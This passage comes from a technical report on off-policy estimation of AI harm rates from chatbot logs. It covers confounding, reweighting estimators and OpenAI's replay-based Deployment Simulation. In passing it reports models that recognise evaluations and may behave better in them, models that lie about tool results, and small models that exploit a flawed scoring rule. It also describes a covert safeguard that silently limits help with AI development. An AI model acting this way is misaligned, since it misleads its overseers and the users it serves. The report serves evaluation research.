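Conditioning on $X$ blocks both paths that run through the context. The path through the choice of model stays open, which is why Jin and Syrgkanis warn that conditioning on context and output alone leaves the self-selection bias in place. If the log records which model answered, the analyst can block that path by also conditioning on $A$.

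Suppose models A and B are both available and 1,000 people send exactly the same question about a sedative. Model A gives a detailed answer 20% of the time, and model B does 80% of the time. Of the 1,000 people, 100 are ill-intentioned, and most of those 100 choose model B. Half of the ill-intentioned people who get a detailed answer go on to hurt somebody, and nobody else does.

| | Model A | Model B | Total |
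|---|---|---|---|
| Ill-intentioned users | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Other users | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Detailed answers | 148 | 208 | 356 |
| Cases of damage | 2 | 32 | 34 |

If everyone received the detailed answer, there would be 50 cases of damage, or 5%. In the log, damage follows 34 of 356 detailed answers, or 9.6%, because the people who received them were disproportionately ill-intentioned. The adjustment formula calculates the rate separately for each model (1.35% for model A and 15.4% for model B) and weights the two by the models' shares of all users, 74% and 26%. The result is 5%, the correct figure. Since model B gives the detailed answer 80% of the time, its harm rate under assignment is 4%, compared with a raw rate of 12.3% among the people who chose it. (Going from the model to the outcome by way of the output like this is called front-door adjustment.)

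The analyst does not need to know which users were ill-intentioned, but both models must sometimes give the detailed answer. If model A never gave it, the log would contain no evidence of what model A's users would do with a detailed answer.

### What is favourable about language models

The calculation works because, among people who sent the same question to the same model, chance alone determined who got the detailed answer. Medical records rarely have this property, because a doctor may choose a treatment based on something never recorded, such as how pale the patient looks. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token from its input and samples one according to those probabilities, so the user can influence the output only through that input. Two people who send the same full input to the same model are therefore in something like a randomized trial, however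 much they differ in other ways.

*Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* explains the standard result in causal inference that measuring all the direct causes of a treatment is enough to adjust for confounding. Here the treatment is the system's output, and its direct causes are the full input and the model with its settings. The company built the system, so it can in principle record all of these without needing to understand its users.

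Jin and Syrgkanis write the property as $U\perp M\mid X,A$, meaning that the user's hidden state and the output are independent given the context and the model. They consider it natural for systems whose behaviour depends on the input and not on who is asking, but limit it to a single round of generation. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*. For routers, which choose a model for each query, they call it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough for back-door adjustment.

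A company may be wrong even about its model's output distribution. In August 2025, Anthropic introduced a bug that sometimes excluded the most probable token. Another bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in answers to English questions. An analyst who recalculated logging probabilities from the correctly working model would get the wrong importance weights for the affected answers.

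### Signals that the log leaves out

In deployed chatbots, routers, classifiers and account settings sit between the user and the model. Whether these open a back-door path depends mainly on what information they use.

In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would soon route some conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, in a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. If such a router's only input is the conversation, conditioning on a log of the full conversation blocks the path from the user's hidden state through the router to the output.

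The analyst still has to know which model gave each answer, because otherwise the logging probabilities will come from the wrong model. A log may store this information separately from the answers. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code recorded each switch from Claude Fable 5 to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, and outside evaluators had to search for these events to tell the two models' answers apart. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded such a switch on about 8% of the tasks in its main index.

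Accidental misrouting has similar effects. Another of Anthropic's bugs in August 2025 sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Such misrouting would distort the logging probabilities, but it would not open a back-door path unless the misrouted users differed from other users in intent or vulnerability.

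Safeguards that use account information are a bigger problem. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as account age, active hours and usage patterns over time. If the model estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT restricts content on subjects such as self-harm and extreme dieting. The signals behind the estimate may not appear in the conversation, and the user's age also affects how much harm an answer does.

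An invented example shows how much bias this could cause. Of 1,000 people who ask the same question about an extreme diet, 100 are minors. A frank answer would harm 10% of the minors and 1% of the adults. The age setting is on for 80 of the minors and replaces the frank answer with a cautious one. The log then contains frank answers to 20 minors and 900 adults. Of these 920 people, 11 come to harm, a rate of 1.2%. If everyone received the frank answer, the rate would be 1.9%. Recording the age setting would not correct the estimate, because accounts with the setting on never receive the frank answer, but it would show the analyst that overlap fails for those accounts.

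Several other safeguards work at the account level. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "a range of account trust signals" among the refinements to its classifiers, and describes programmes that offer verified security and life science organizations access with fewer restrictions. OpenAI sent suspicious cybersecurity traffic from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. OpenAI presented this as a way to spare legitimate users from having to join its verification programme, but it would also make harm rates easier to estimate, because a request-level check depends only on the context.

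Memory causes the same difficulty if the log stores only what the user typed. A remembered diagnosis or occupation can change both the system's answer and what the user does with that answer. Anthropic's classifiers read memory, files, search results and material from connected services, so something the user never typed can trigger a switch to another model.

Some interventions leave the model's name unchanged. The original system card for Claude Fable 5, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), described a safeguard that would weaken the model's help with developing advanced language models by modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. Users would not be told. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable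 5* that, a day after the model's release and following protests from researchers, the company decided to make the safeguard visible. This safeguard was not aimed at the kinds of harm discussed here, but 0.03% is 30 conversations per 100,000, more than the 25 harmful ones per 100,000 in the earlier labelling example. An unrecorded safeguard that acts on so little traffic could still affect most of the harmful cases.

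Prompts, settings and safeguards also change over time. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes: a lower default for how long the models reasoned, a bug that kept deleting their earlier reasoning, and a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. Each change affected different traffic at different times, while the model names stayed the same. Users could override the reasoning default, so the reasoning setting partly depended on the user. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company retrained a classifier in August 2026 and reduced Fable 5's biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. Biology conversations from before and after that change therefore come from substantially different logging policies.

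### Verdicts on text and damage in the world

How much the unlogged signals matter depends on the outcome $Y$. If $Y$ is the verdict of a grader who reads the full context and the answer, the user's hidden state $U$ does not directly affect $Y$. For example, a frank answer about an extreme diet gets the same verdict whether a minor or an adult received it. Every back-door path through an unlogged signal either includes the arrow $U\to Y$, which is absent here, or runs through the recorded context, so conditioning on the context is enough to block these paths.

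An unlogged signal can still affect the estimate. If model B will run behind the same age safeguard, its harm rate depends on how often the safeguard is active in each context, which the log does not show. The log then identifies the rate only for a version of model B that does not use the signal.

The arrow from $U$ to $Y$ can also reappear when the verdict is based on text. If a standard applies only to under-18s, the verdict depends on the user's age. A reply that encourages fasting may look harmless to a grader who cannot see that the chatbot's memory mentions an eating disorder. If $Y$ is the user's own rating, the arrow is nearly always present. Jin and Syrgkanis give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, chooses a model known for it and rates its summaries more favourably.

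If $Y$ is damage in the world, the user's hidden state affects it directly, because different users do different things with the same answer, as with the nurse and the poisoner who asked about a sedative. Anthropic says in its account of the biology safeguards that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, so an analyst cannot reliably infer their intent from the context.

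Any unlogged signal related to intent then biases the estimate, and effective safeguards can make the bias worse. For example, a safeguard that perfectly identified who would misuse an answer would give detailed answers only to people who would do no damage with them. The log would contain many detailed answers and no damage, and an analyst who did not know about the safeguard would conclude that detailed answers were safe to give to everyone.

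The table shows what these rules imply for several versions of the graph if overlap holds and the log contains the outcome. $S$ is an account-level signal or setting, and $R$ is a router's decision.

| Arrow or path present | Does the log identify the rate of harmful verdicts? | Does it identify the rate of damage? | What the company must log |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X\to M$, with one fixed model | Yes | Yes | Full input, output and model version |
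| $U\to A\to M$: users choose the model | Yes | Yes, if the analyst conditions on $A$ | The model that answered |
| $X\to R\to M$: a router reads only the logged context | Yes | Yes | The model that answered and the router's version |
| $U\to S\to M$, with $S$ unlogged | Only for a target policy that ignores $S$ | No | The setting in force at each turn, and the text of any memory |
| Prompt or version changes during the log | Yes | Only if the users who send a given context stay similar | Date, system prompt and version |
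| $A\to Y$: users trust some models more | Yes, if the grader does not see the model's name | No, for a model that users have not yet tried | No log is enough; this takes an experiment |
| One user's output affects another's outcome | Yes, unless it also changes the other user's output | No | Links between users, and usually an experiment on whole groups |

Logging more signals means keeping more information about users, which companies have reasons to limit. Anthropic found in 2025 that its privacy controls, which restrict when engineers can look at conversations, made its bugs harder to investigate. But a log does not need to contain everything a safeguard uses. If an age estimate affects the output only by turning a setting on or off, recording whether the setting was on blocks the path from the estimate to the output, and the company does not have to store the estimate or the activity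 patterns behind it. Memory is harder to reduce this way because its text goes directly into the model's input.

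## Reweighting logged outputs to stand for another model

When the four conditions hold, the log identifies model B's harm rate, but somebody still has to calculate it. The basic method is the weighted average of labels described earlier. Statisticians call the logging probability a propensity, hence the method's name, inverse propensity scoring, or IPS. For a log of $n$ records,

$$\hat\theta_{\text{IPS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,Y_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi_B(M_i\mid X_i)}{\pi_A(M_i\mid X_i)}.$$

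Write $q(x,m)$ for the average outcome when people who send context $x$ receive answer $m$. In any one context, the average of $wY$ over model A's answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_A[wY\mid X=x]=\sum_m \pi_A(m\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_B(m\mid x)}{\pi_A(m\mid x)}\,q(x,m)$$
$$\phantom{\mathbb{E}_A[wY\mid X=x]}=\sum_m \pi_B(m\mid x)\,q(x,m).$$

The logging probability cancels, and the second line is model B's harm rate in that context. Averaging over contexts gives $\theta_B$, so IPS is unbiased. The cancellation works only if overlap holds.

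### Ten logged answers

Suppose ten people send the same borderline question, and the models can give only three answers to it. Model A's log looks like this:

| Answer | Times in the log | $\pi_A$ | $\pi_B$ | Weight $w$ | Harmful ($Y$) | Predicted harm ($\hat q$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Detailed instructions | 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 1 | 0.7 |

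Only the detailed instructions are harmful, so the true harm rate on this question is 0.1 for model A and 0.4 for model B. IPS estimates model B's rate as $(2\times4)/10=0.80$. This is too high because model A happened to give the detailed answer twice in ten responses instead of the expected once, and each occurrence is weighted by four. Three occurrences would have given an estimate of 1.20, which is impossible for a harm rate.

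Self-normalized IPS prevents impossible values by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iY_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The weights in the table add up to 13.5, so the estimate is $8/13.5=0.59$. This version has a small bias that disappears as the log grows, and it usually varies less.

### Adding a prediction of harm

The last column of the table belongs to a different approach, the direct method. The analyst trains a model $\hat q(x,m)$ to predict the outcome of each answer, then averages its predictions over the answers model B would give:

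$$\hat\theta_{\text{DM}}=\frac1n\sum_i\sum_m \pi_B(m\mid X_i)\,\hat q(X_i,m).$$

In the example, this is $0.3\times0+0.3\times0.1+0.4\times0.7=0.31$. The direct method needs no logging probabilities, but any systematic error in the predictions carries over to the estimate. Here the estimate would stay at 0.31 however large the log became. With free text, the analyst cannot sum over all possible answers and instead samples some from model B. If $\hat q$ is an automated grader, this amounts to replay.

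Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two approaches for logs of this kind. The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the weighted log to correct the predictions:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DR}}=\hat\theta_{\text{DM}}+\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,\big(Y_i-\hat q(X_i,M_i)\big).$$

The three general explanations each contribute $1\times(0-0.1)$ to the sum, and the two detailed answers each contribute $4\times(1-0.7)$. The correction is $(-0.3+2.4)/10=0.21$, and the estimate is 0.52. The direct method is closer to 0.4 in this log, but over many logs of ten records the doubly robust estimates average exactly 0.4. Their standard error is 0.12, compared with 0.38 for IPS, because the weights multiply only the prediction errors.

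The name comes from what happens when one ingredient is wrong. If the analyst uses weights $\hat w$ in place of the correct $w$, the bias is

$$\mathbb{E}_A\big[(\hat w-w)\,(q-\hat q)\big],$$

which is zero if either the weights or the predictions are right. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, proved that a good model of either the outcomes or the past policy is enough for an accurate estimate, and found lower variance than with earlier methods in their experiments.

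| Estimator | Result in the example | Value in a very large log | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.80 | 0.40 | Both models' probabilities for every logged output |
| Self-normalized IPS | 0.59 | 0.40 | The same |
| Direct method | 0.31 | 0.31 | Accurate predictions, and answers or probabilities from model B |
| Doubly robust | 0.52 | 0.40 | All of the above, though either the weights or the predictions may be wrong |

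### What "doubly robust" does not cover

Double robustness does not protect against confounders missing from the log. In the earlier extreme-diet example, an unlogged age setting kept the frank answer from most minors. For a model that always gives the frank answer, IPS, a prediction model fitted to the log and the doubly robust estimator would all estimate a harm rate of 1.2%, when the true rate is 1.9%. The estimates are wrong even though the propensities and the prediction model describe the log perfectly, because the people who received the frank answer were not typical of those who asked. Frauen and colleagues separate identification from estimation, and double robustness helps only with estimation.

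Agreement between estimators is therefore weak evidence, although disagreement can be informative. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of computer-generated treatment policies for stroke patients, required a doubly robust estimate to fall within 0.02 of a direct one. The gap was 0.055 before the researchers adjusted the outcome measure for confounding and 0.007 afterward. The same check would have found no gap in the diet example.

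### Why long answers defeat the weights

A chatbot's answer is a sequence of tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text so far. The importance weight of an answer with $T$ tokens is therefore also a product:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_B(m_t\mid x,m_{<t})}{\pi_A(m_t\mid x,m_{<t})}.$$

Small differences per token multiply into enormous differences between answers. Suppose that the logarithm of each token's ratio has a variance of 0.01, so that the two models' probabilities typically differ by about 10%, and that the ratios are independent. The logarithm of the weight then has a variance of $0.01\,T$ and is roughly normal, which makes the weight log-normal. Because the average weight must be 1, the average squared weight is $e^{0.01T}$, and the effective sample size introduced earlier becomes

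$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}\approx\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_A[w^2]}=e^{-0.01T}.$$

For a 500-token answer, this is $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. Half of the logged answers have a weight below 0.08, and the 1.3% with the largest weights carry half of the total weight. A million records are about as informative as 6,700 answers taken directly from model B. At a harm rate of 25 per 100,000, we would expect fewer than two of those 6,700 to be harmful.

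The effective sample shrinks rapidly as outputs get longer. With 100 tokens it is 37% of the log, and with 1,000 tokens it is 45 records in a million. Reweighting a whole conversation with 20 answers of 500 tokens each would leave a fraction $e^{-100}$ of the log, and no log is large enough for that. An analyst can instead keep the earlier turns as fixed context and weight only the last answer, but the result describes how model B would continue conversations whose earlier answers came from model A.

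Researchers who train language models on outputs from slightly older versions face the same problem, which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) calls the "curse of the horizon". It also arises with shorter sequences of decisions. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample of 2.1 patients out of 500 for a language model's treatment choices. One patient accounted for 63% of the total weight, even though the researchers capped the ratio at each step and the cap affected 89% of steps. In the stroke study, the effective sample was 94 of 44,894 patients and the largest weight was about $10^{15}$.

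*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) provides the best measurements on chatbot text. It uses 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the logging policy. When the log was reweighted to stand for a larger Llama model, the effective sample size was 0.7% of the log. For the same Llama 3.3 with a different system prompt, it was 0.6%. Changing the system prompt, which a company might consider minor, can therefore make nearly the whole log useless for reweighting.

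Landesberg and Narayan also tested a copy of the logging model that differed only in its random seed. All of its weights should have been 1, yet the effective sample size was 26% of the actual one. They had obtained the probabilities by feeding the recorded text back into the models, and they attribute much of the error to rounding and to hosting software that did not always return the same numbers. *PipelineRL* (2025), another paper on training, lists further reasons why probabilities shift between systems supposedly running the same model, such as quantization (storing the model's parameters at lower precision). A company can avoid errors in the denominator by recording each token's probability when the model generates it, but it still has to run model B over old text to get the numerator. Outside researchers often cannot calculate either, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer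 this kind of rescoring for their chat models at the time of the study.

### Clipping

A common response to huge weights is to clip them, replacing $w$ by $\min(w,c)$ for some limit $c$. This lowers the variance, but it also removes part of the harm from the estimate. For IPS the bias is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_A\big[\max(w-c,\,0)\;Y\big],$$

which is never positive. Clipping can only make model B look safer than it is.

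In the log-normal example with 500-token answers, clipping weights at 10 raises the effective sample size from 0.7% to about 13% of the records. Suppose the true rate is 25 per 100,000 and harmful answers have the same spread of weights as harmless ones. With a million records, clipping lowers the standard error from 19 to 3, but it also lowers the average estimate from 25 to about 16, so a typical 95% interval, 10 to 21, excludes the true rate. Self-normalizing the clipped weights would correct this bias, but only because harm is unrelated to the weights here. If model B is more dangerous than model A, harmful answers tend to have large weights, which clipping reduces the most.

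A high effective sample size after such treatment can therefore be misleading. Landesberg and Narayan smoothed their weights with a more elaborate method and raised the effective sample size above 80% for every model. But when they used the weighted log to judge which of two models gave better answers, they were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They attribute this to the log rarely containing the kind of text the other models typically write. For models other than the copy, only 19% to 49% of logged answers were of that kind. They advise against relying on the log when this share is below 70%.

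The effective sample size for the changed system prompt was 95%, which means that the weights have a standard deviation of only about 0.23 around 1. When the weights are this close to equal, the reweighted log is nearly the same as the original, and its average mostly describes the model that produced it. Analysts should report the effective sample size both before and after any clipping or smoothing.

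Even the untreated figure measures only how much the new model differs from the old one. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* reports an experiment on small models trained to play a word game with 156 possible moves, few enough to compute the weights exactly. Some of the models had learned to exploit a flawed scoring rule while playing worse. The effective sample size was 0.00 of the log for every one of these models, but it was only 0.03 for the model that had improved most by honest play. Where the models overlapped, reweighting worked well, giving an estimate of 0.397 for a policy whose measured value was between 0.385 and 0.401. The study was exploratory and used a single training seed, but it agrees with the formula that any change in behaviour can make the weights collapse, whether or not the change is harmful.

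### Requests that the logging model always refused

IPS can fail badly without overlap, as when the logged model refuses requests that the other model would sometimes answer. Suppose model A refuses every request of some kind, and 10,000 of a million logged conversations contain such a request. Model B would refuse 70% of them and give instructions in the other 30%, and half of those instructions would be harmful. Model B would then produce 1,500 harmful answers, or 150 per 100,000 conversations. For these requests, the log contains only refusals, each with a weight of 0.7 and no harm, so IPS estimates zero harm.

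*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that the bias of IPS is always minus the expected outcome on the actions that the logging policy never takes. Neither more data nor clipping reduces this bias, because it comes from missing records rather than extreme weights. The doubly robust estimator fills in the missing outcomes with the predictions $\hat q$, but no logged answers exist to correct them.

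A language model seldom has exactly zero probability of complying, but a tiny probability is hardly better. If model A gives the instructions once in a million such requests, a harmful answer appears in the log in roughly one month out of 200. That answer has a weight of 300,000, which puts the month's estimated harm rate at 30%. In the other 199 months, these requests add nothing to the estimate. The average over all 200 months is correct, but no single month's estimate is useful.

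The average weight can reveal this problem. It should be close to 1, but among the affected requests it is 0.7. Across the whole log it is 0.997, and the random variation of text weights would hide a shortfall that small. The analyst therefore has to check each topic separately.

Sachdeva and colleagues consider three remedies in the related task of training a new policy from a log. The first is to forbid any action that the old policy never took. For a harm rate, this would mean evaluating a version of model B that refuses whatever model A refused, which is not the model the company plans to release. The second is to extrapolate from similar cases, such as answers to related requests that model A did not refuse, but the estimate is then only as good as the extrapolation. The third, which they found particularly effective, is to consider only policies that rarely take actions the old policy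 never took. An analyst could similarly use the log only for close relatives of model A.

### Weighting by meaning

Two answers can share hardly any wording and still give the same advice. If only the advice matters for harm, the analyst can compare how often the two models give that advice and ignore the wording. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, introduced this idea for recommender systems with thousands of products. They describe each action by an embedding $e$, which may be a list of numbers or simply a category such as a film's genre, and use the marginal weight

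$$w(x,e)=\frac{p(e\mid x,\pi_B)}{p(e\mid x,\pi_A)},$$

where $p(e\mid x,\pi)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ produces some action with embedding $e$. In their small illustration, the logging policy never takes one of three actions, and the largest ordinary weight is 4. All three embeddings do occur under the logging policy, with weights of 1.5, 0.55 and 1.2, so the estimate becomes possible and more stable.

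Marginal weights require the assumption that the action affects the outcome only through its embedding. If the embedding for a chatbot's response is its category, such as "refusal", "general explanation" or "detailed instructions", then all detailed instructions in a given context must be equally harmful. The assumption fails if model B is more competent than model A. If 10% of model A's detailed answers are harmful and 30% of model B's are, the weights correct for how often model B gives detailed answers, but the estimate still uses model A's 10% harm rate for those answers.

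In simulations with 10,000 records, Saito and Joachims found that IPS had 1.4 times the mean squared error of their method when there were 10 actions, and 12 times when there were 5,000. Their method became more accurate when some of the relevant features were hidden from it. With 20 features, its error was lowest when four were missing, because coarser descriptions reduce variance more than they increase bias. On data from an online fashion shop with 240 items, a version that chose its features automatically beat IPS in about 80% of runs. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) later removed the need to choose features by hand by taking them from a model trained to predict the outcome.

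Early work on language models kept the number of possible answers small. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people's rankings of one model's answers could be used to evaluate another model. The experiment used 500 prompts, each with seven existing answers treated as the only possible ones. Microsoft's Phi3 was the logging policy and Meta's Llama3 was the target, and the goal was to estimate how often the target's first choice would match people's favourite. Ordinary IPS, which weights the exact order in which the logging policy lists its answers, did worst. A version that weights only the set of answers shown did best when the list had more than two. Ignoring the order removes most of the variation in the weights, because seven answers can be arranged in 5,040 orders but form only one complete set. The experiment shows that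 human feedback on one model can help evaluate another when the possible answers are few, but it doesn't address the harder case of free text.

A deployed system can be designed to choose among only a few options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluated a coaching chatbot using weights based on its choice of tool and conversational style at each turn, but not on its wording. At most 0.29% of the weights reached the clipping limit of 50. Such weights can show the effect of choosing tools or styles differently, but not of switching to a new model that words its answers differently.

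With free text, someone has to define the categories or learn them. Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, learn a small number of codes that predict the outcome and occur across many contexts. They note that a text generator's repeated answers often vary in wording but seldom in basic approach. Their goal is to improve an existing system, so they can let that system write the answers and keep only those with the desired code. This guarantees that the answers within each code are like the logged ones. Model B writes its own answers, so an evaluation of it has no such guarantee.

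### OTROPE

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, do without both categories and token probabilities. Their method starts with $n$ human-labelled answers from model A, $N$ unlabelled answers from model B, and an automated grader $\hat g$. It has four steps:

1. The grader scores all the answers from both models.
2. An embedding model turns every prompt and answer, written $Z_i$ for model A and $\tilde Z_j$ for model B, into a point in space, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
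3. An algorithm chooses weights for the labelled answers so that, taken together, they resemble model B's answers as closely as possible.
4. The weighted errors of the grader on the labelled answers correct its average score for model B.

The third step uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one pile of earth into the shape of another with the least effort. Let $c_{ij}$ be the distance between labelled answer $i$ and new answer $j$, and $\Gamma_{ij}$ the amount moved between them. The algorithm minimizes $\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}c_{ij}$, subject to

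$$\sum_j\Gamma_{ij}=w_i,\qquad \sum_i\Gamma_{ij}=\frac1N.$$

Because the weights $w_i$ are free, the exact solution is simple: each new answer gives its share of $1/N$ to the nearest labelled answer. If a labelled answer is the nearest one for 30 of 1,000 new answers, its weight is 0.03. Xiang and colleagues use a smoothed version that spreads each share over several neighbours. The final estimate is

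$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j}\hat g(\tilde Z_j)+\sum_{i}w_i\big(Y_i-\hat g(Z_i)\big),$$

which is prediction-powered inference with a weighted correction.

The estimate converges to the true value under two main assumptions. Model A's answers must cover the region of the embedding space where model B's answers lie, and the grader's error must change smoothly across that space. The estimate also converges if the grader is accurate, whatever the weights are. Convergence may be slow, because one term in the error shrinks as $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $n$ is the number of labels and $d_0$ is roughly the number of dimensions in which the answers really vary. If $d_0$ is 10, halving this term takes about 1,000 times as many labels.

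Xiang and colleagues tested the method on two collections of human preferences, estimating how often people would prefer the target model's answers to those of its opponents. The table gives the average absolute error when several small language models served jointly as the grader and the researchers combined their verdicts with learned weights:

| Target | Importance weighting | Doubly robust | Prediction-powered inference | OTROPE |
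|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.414 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.272 | 0.065 | 0.075 | 0.010 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.273 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.103 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers | 0.263 | 0.129 | 0.105 | 0.071 |

OTROPE had the lowest error in every row, although for Claude 3.5 Sonnet its lead was small compared with its variation between runs. With a much cruder embedding based on word counts, the doubly robust estimator was slightly better in one of four comparisons and tied in another. The older methods were also at a disadvantage because token probabilities were not available, so the researchers had to estimate the importance weights with a classifier. A company that has recorded its own logging probabilities might get better results from the doubly robust estimator, at least for short answers.

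The errors in the table are very large compared with harm rates. Even the smallest, one percentage point, is 40 times a rate of 25 per 100,000. Errors would probably be smaller for a rarer outcome, but the experiments measured preferences, which are far from rare, and covered nothing comparable to harm. They also covered only single answers, not conversations.

The smoothness assumption is also doubtful for harm. Two answers about a sedative may differ only in the dose and be very close in the embedding space, while one is safe and the other lethal. If the grader's scores don't reflect the dose, its error will differ sharply between these neighbouring points. Refusals also remain a problem. When model B answers a request that model A always refused, the nearest labelled answer may be a refusal or an answer to a different question, and the algorithm still gives it the weight. Unusually long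 distances would identify these cases, and people could then label model B's answers directly, since OTROPE already requires the company to generate them.

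## Replaying logged conversations with a new model

A company that can already run model B does not have to infer its answers from model A's. It can take the contexts from the log, have model B answer them afresh, and grade the new answers. This is replay. Write $\tilde M_i$ for model B's answer to the logged context $X_i$, and $g$ for the grader's verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The estimate is a plain average:

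$$\hat\theta_{\text{replay}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g(X_i,\tilde M_i),\qquad \tilde M_i\sim\pi_B(\cdot\mid X_i).$$

Replay is still off-policy estimation, because the contexts come from model A's log and the harm rate being estimated is model B's. But model B generates the answers itself, so the analyst needs no importance weights. In the earlier example, reweighting a million logged answers of 500 tokens left an effective sample size of about 6,700, whereas replaying keeps the full million. Overlap is no longer a problem either, because the company can run model B on requests that model A refused and see how it answers.

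The recorded outcomes don't apply to model B, because users were reacting to model A's answers and have not seen the new ones. Replay can therefore estimate how often model B produces harmful output, as judged by a grader, but not how much harm people would do or suffer as a result.

### Deployment Simulation step by step

OpenAI calls its version of replay Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues tested it on four of the company's reasoning models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from a filtered part of ChatGPT's traffic between August 2025 and March 2026. The procedure has five steps:

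1. The researchers pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and delete everything after it.
2. The candidate model writes the next answer, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
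4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix a grading prompt for each category, and measure how often the answers fall into it. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After the release, they apply the same grading prompts to the new model's real traffic and compare.

Eleven of the 20 categories on the list covered disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine covered misaligned behaviour and related signs, such as lying about what a tool had returned. For those nine categories, the grader, GPT-5 Thinking, also read the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

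Using one grader for both the forecast and the check makes them comparable, but it also hides the grader's errors. Suppose the grader raises 50 false alarms per 100,000 answers and the true rate triples from 5 to 15 per 100,000. The apparent rate rises only from 55 to 65, so a forecast of no change would look fairly accurate.

Models often recognize purpose-built tests and may behave better in them than they would in service. Replayed conversations are harder to tell from real traffic. According to OpenAI, when GPT-5.2 was asked to distinguish evaluations from real traffic, it classified at least 98.9% of conventional test conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

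### How good the forecasts were

GPT-5.4 was the strictest test because Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts before seeing the real rates. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second, final set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they worked out in retrospect what the method would have predicted.

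Perhaps the simplest thing to predict before a release is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI had previously relied on "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over the three releases after GPT-5, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for challenging prompts. When smaller changes are included, replay was correct in 20 of 27 cases and challenging prompts in 16.

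Replay clearly did better than challenging prompts, but the comparison rests on few cases. A score of 12 out of 13 is compatible with a long-run success rate from 64% to almost 100%. Three of the six misses by challenging prompts concerned extremism, where the measured rate of unsafe answers was zero for every model, so the prompts could not predict a change in either direction. Replay's one miss was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, where the simulated rate fell from 56 to 38 per 100,000 while the real rate rose from 53 to 89.

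The forecasts of the rates themselves were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. Across all 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. Both methods had a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

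Williams and colleagues had predicted that replay would beat this naive forecast, and their results did not support the prediction. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. Replay did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse ($p=0.66$). The table gives some of the categories, in cases per 100,000 answers:

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, observed |
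|---|---|---|---|
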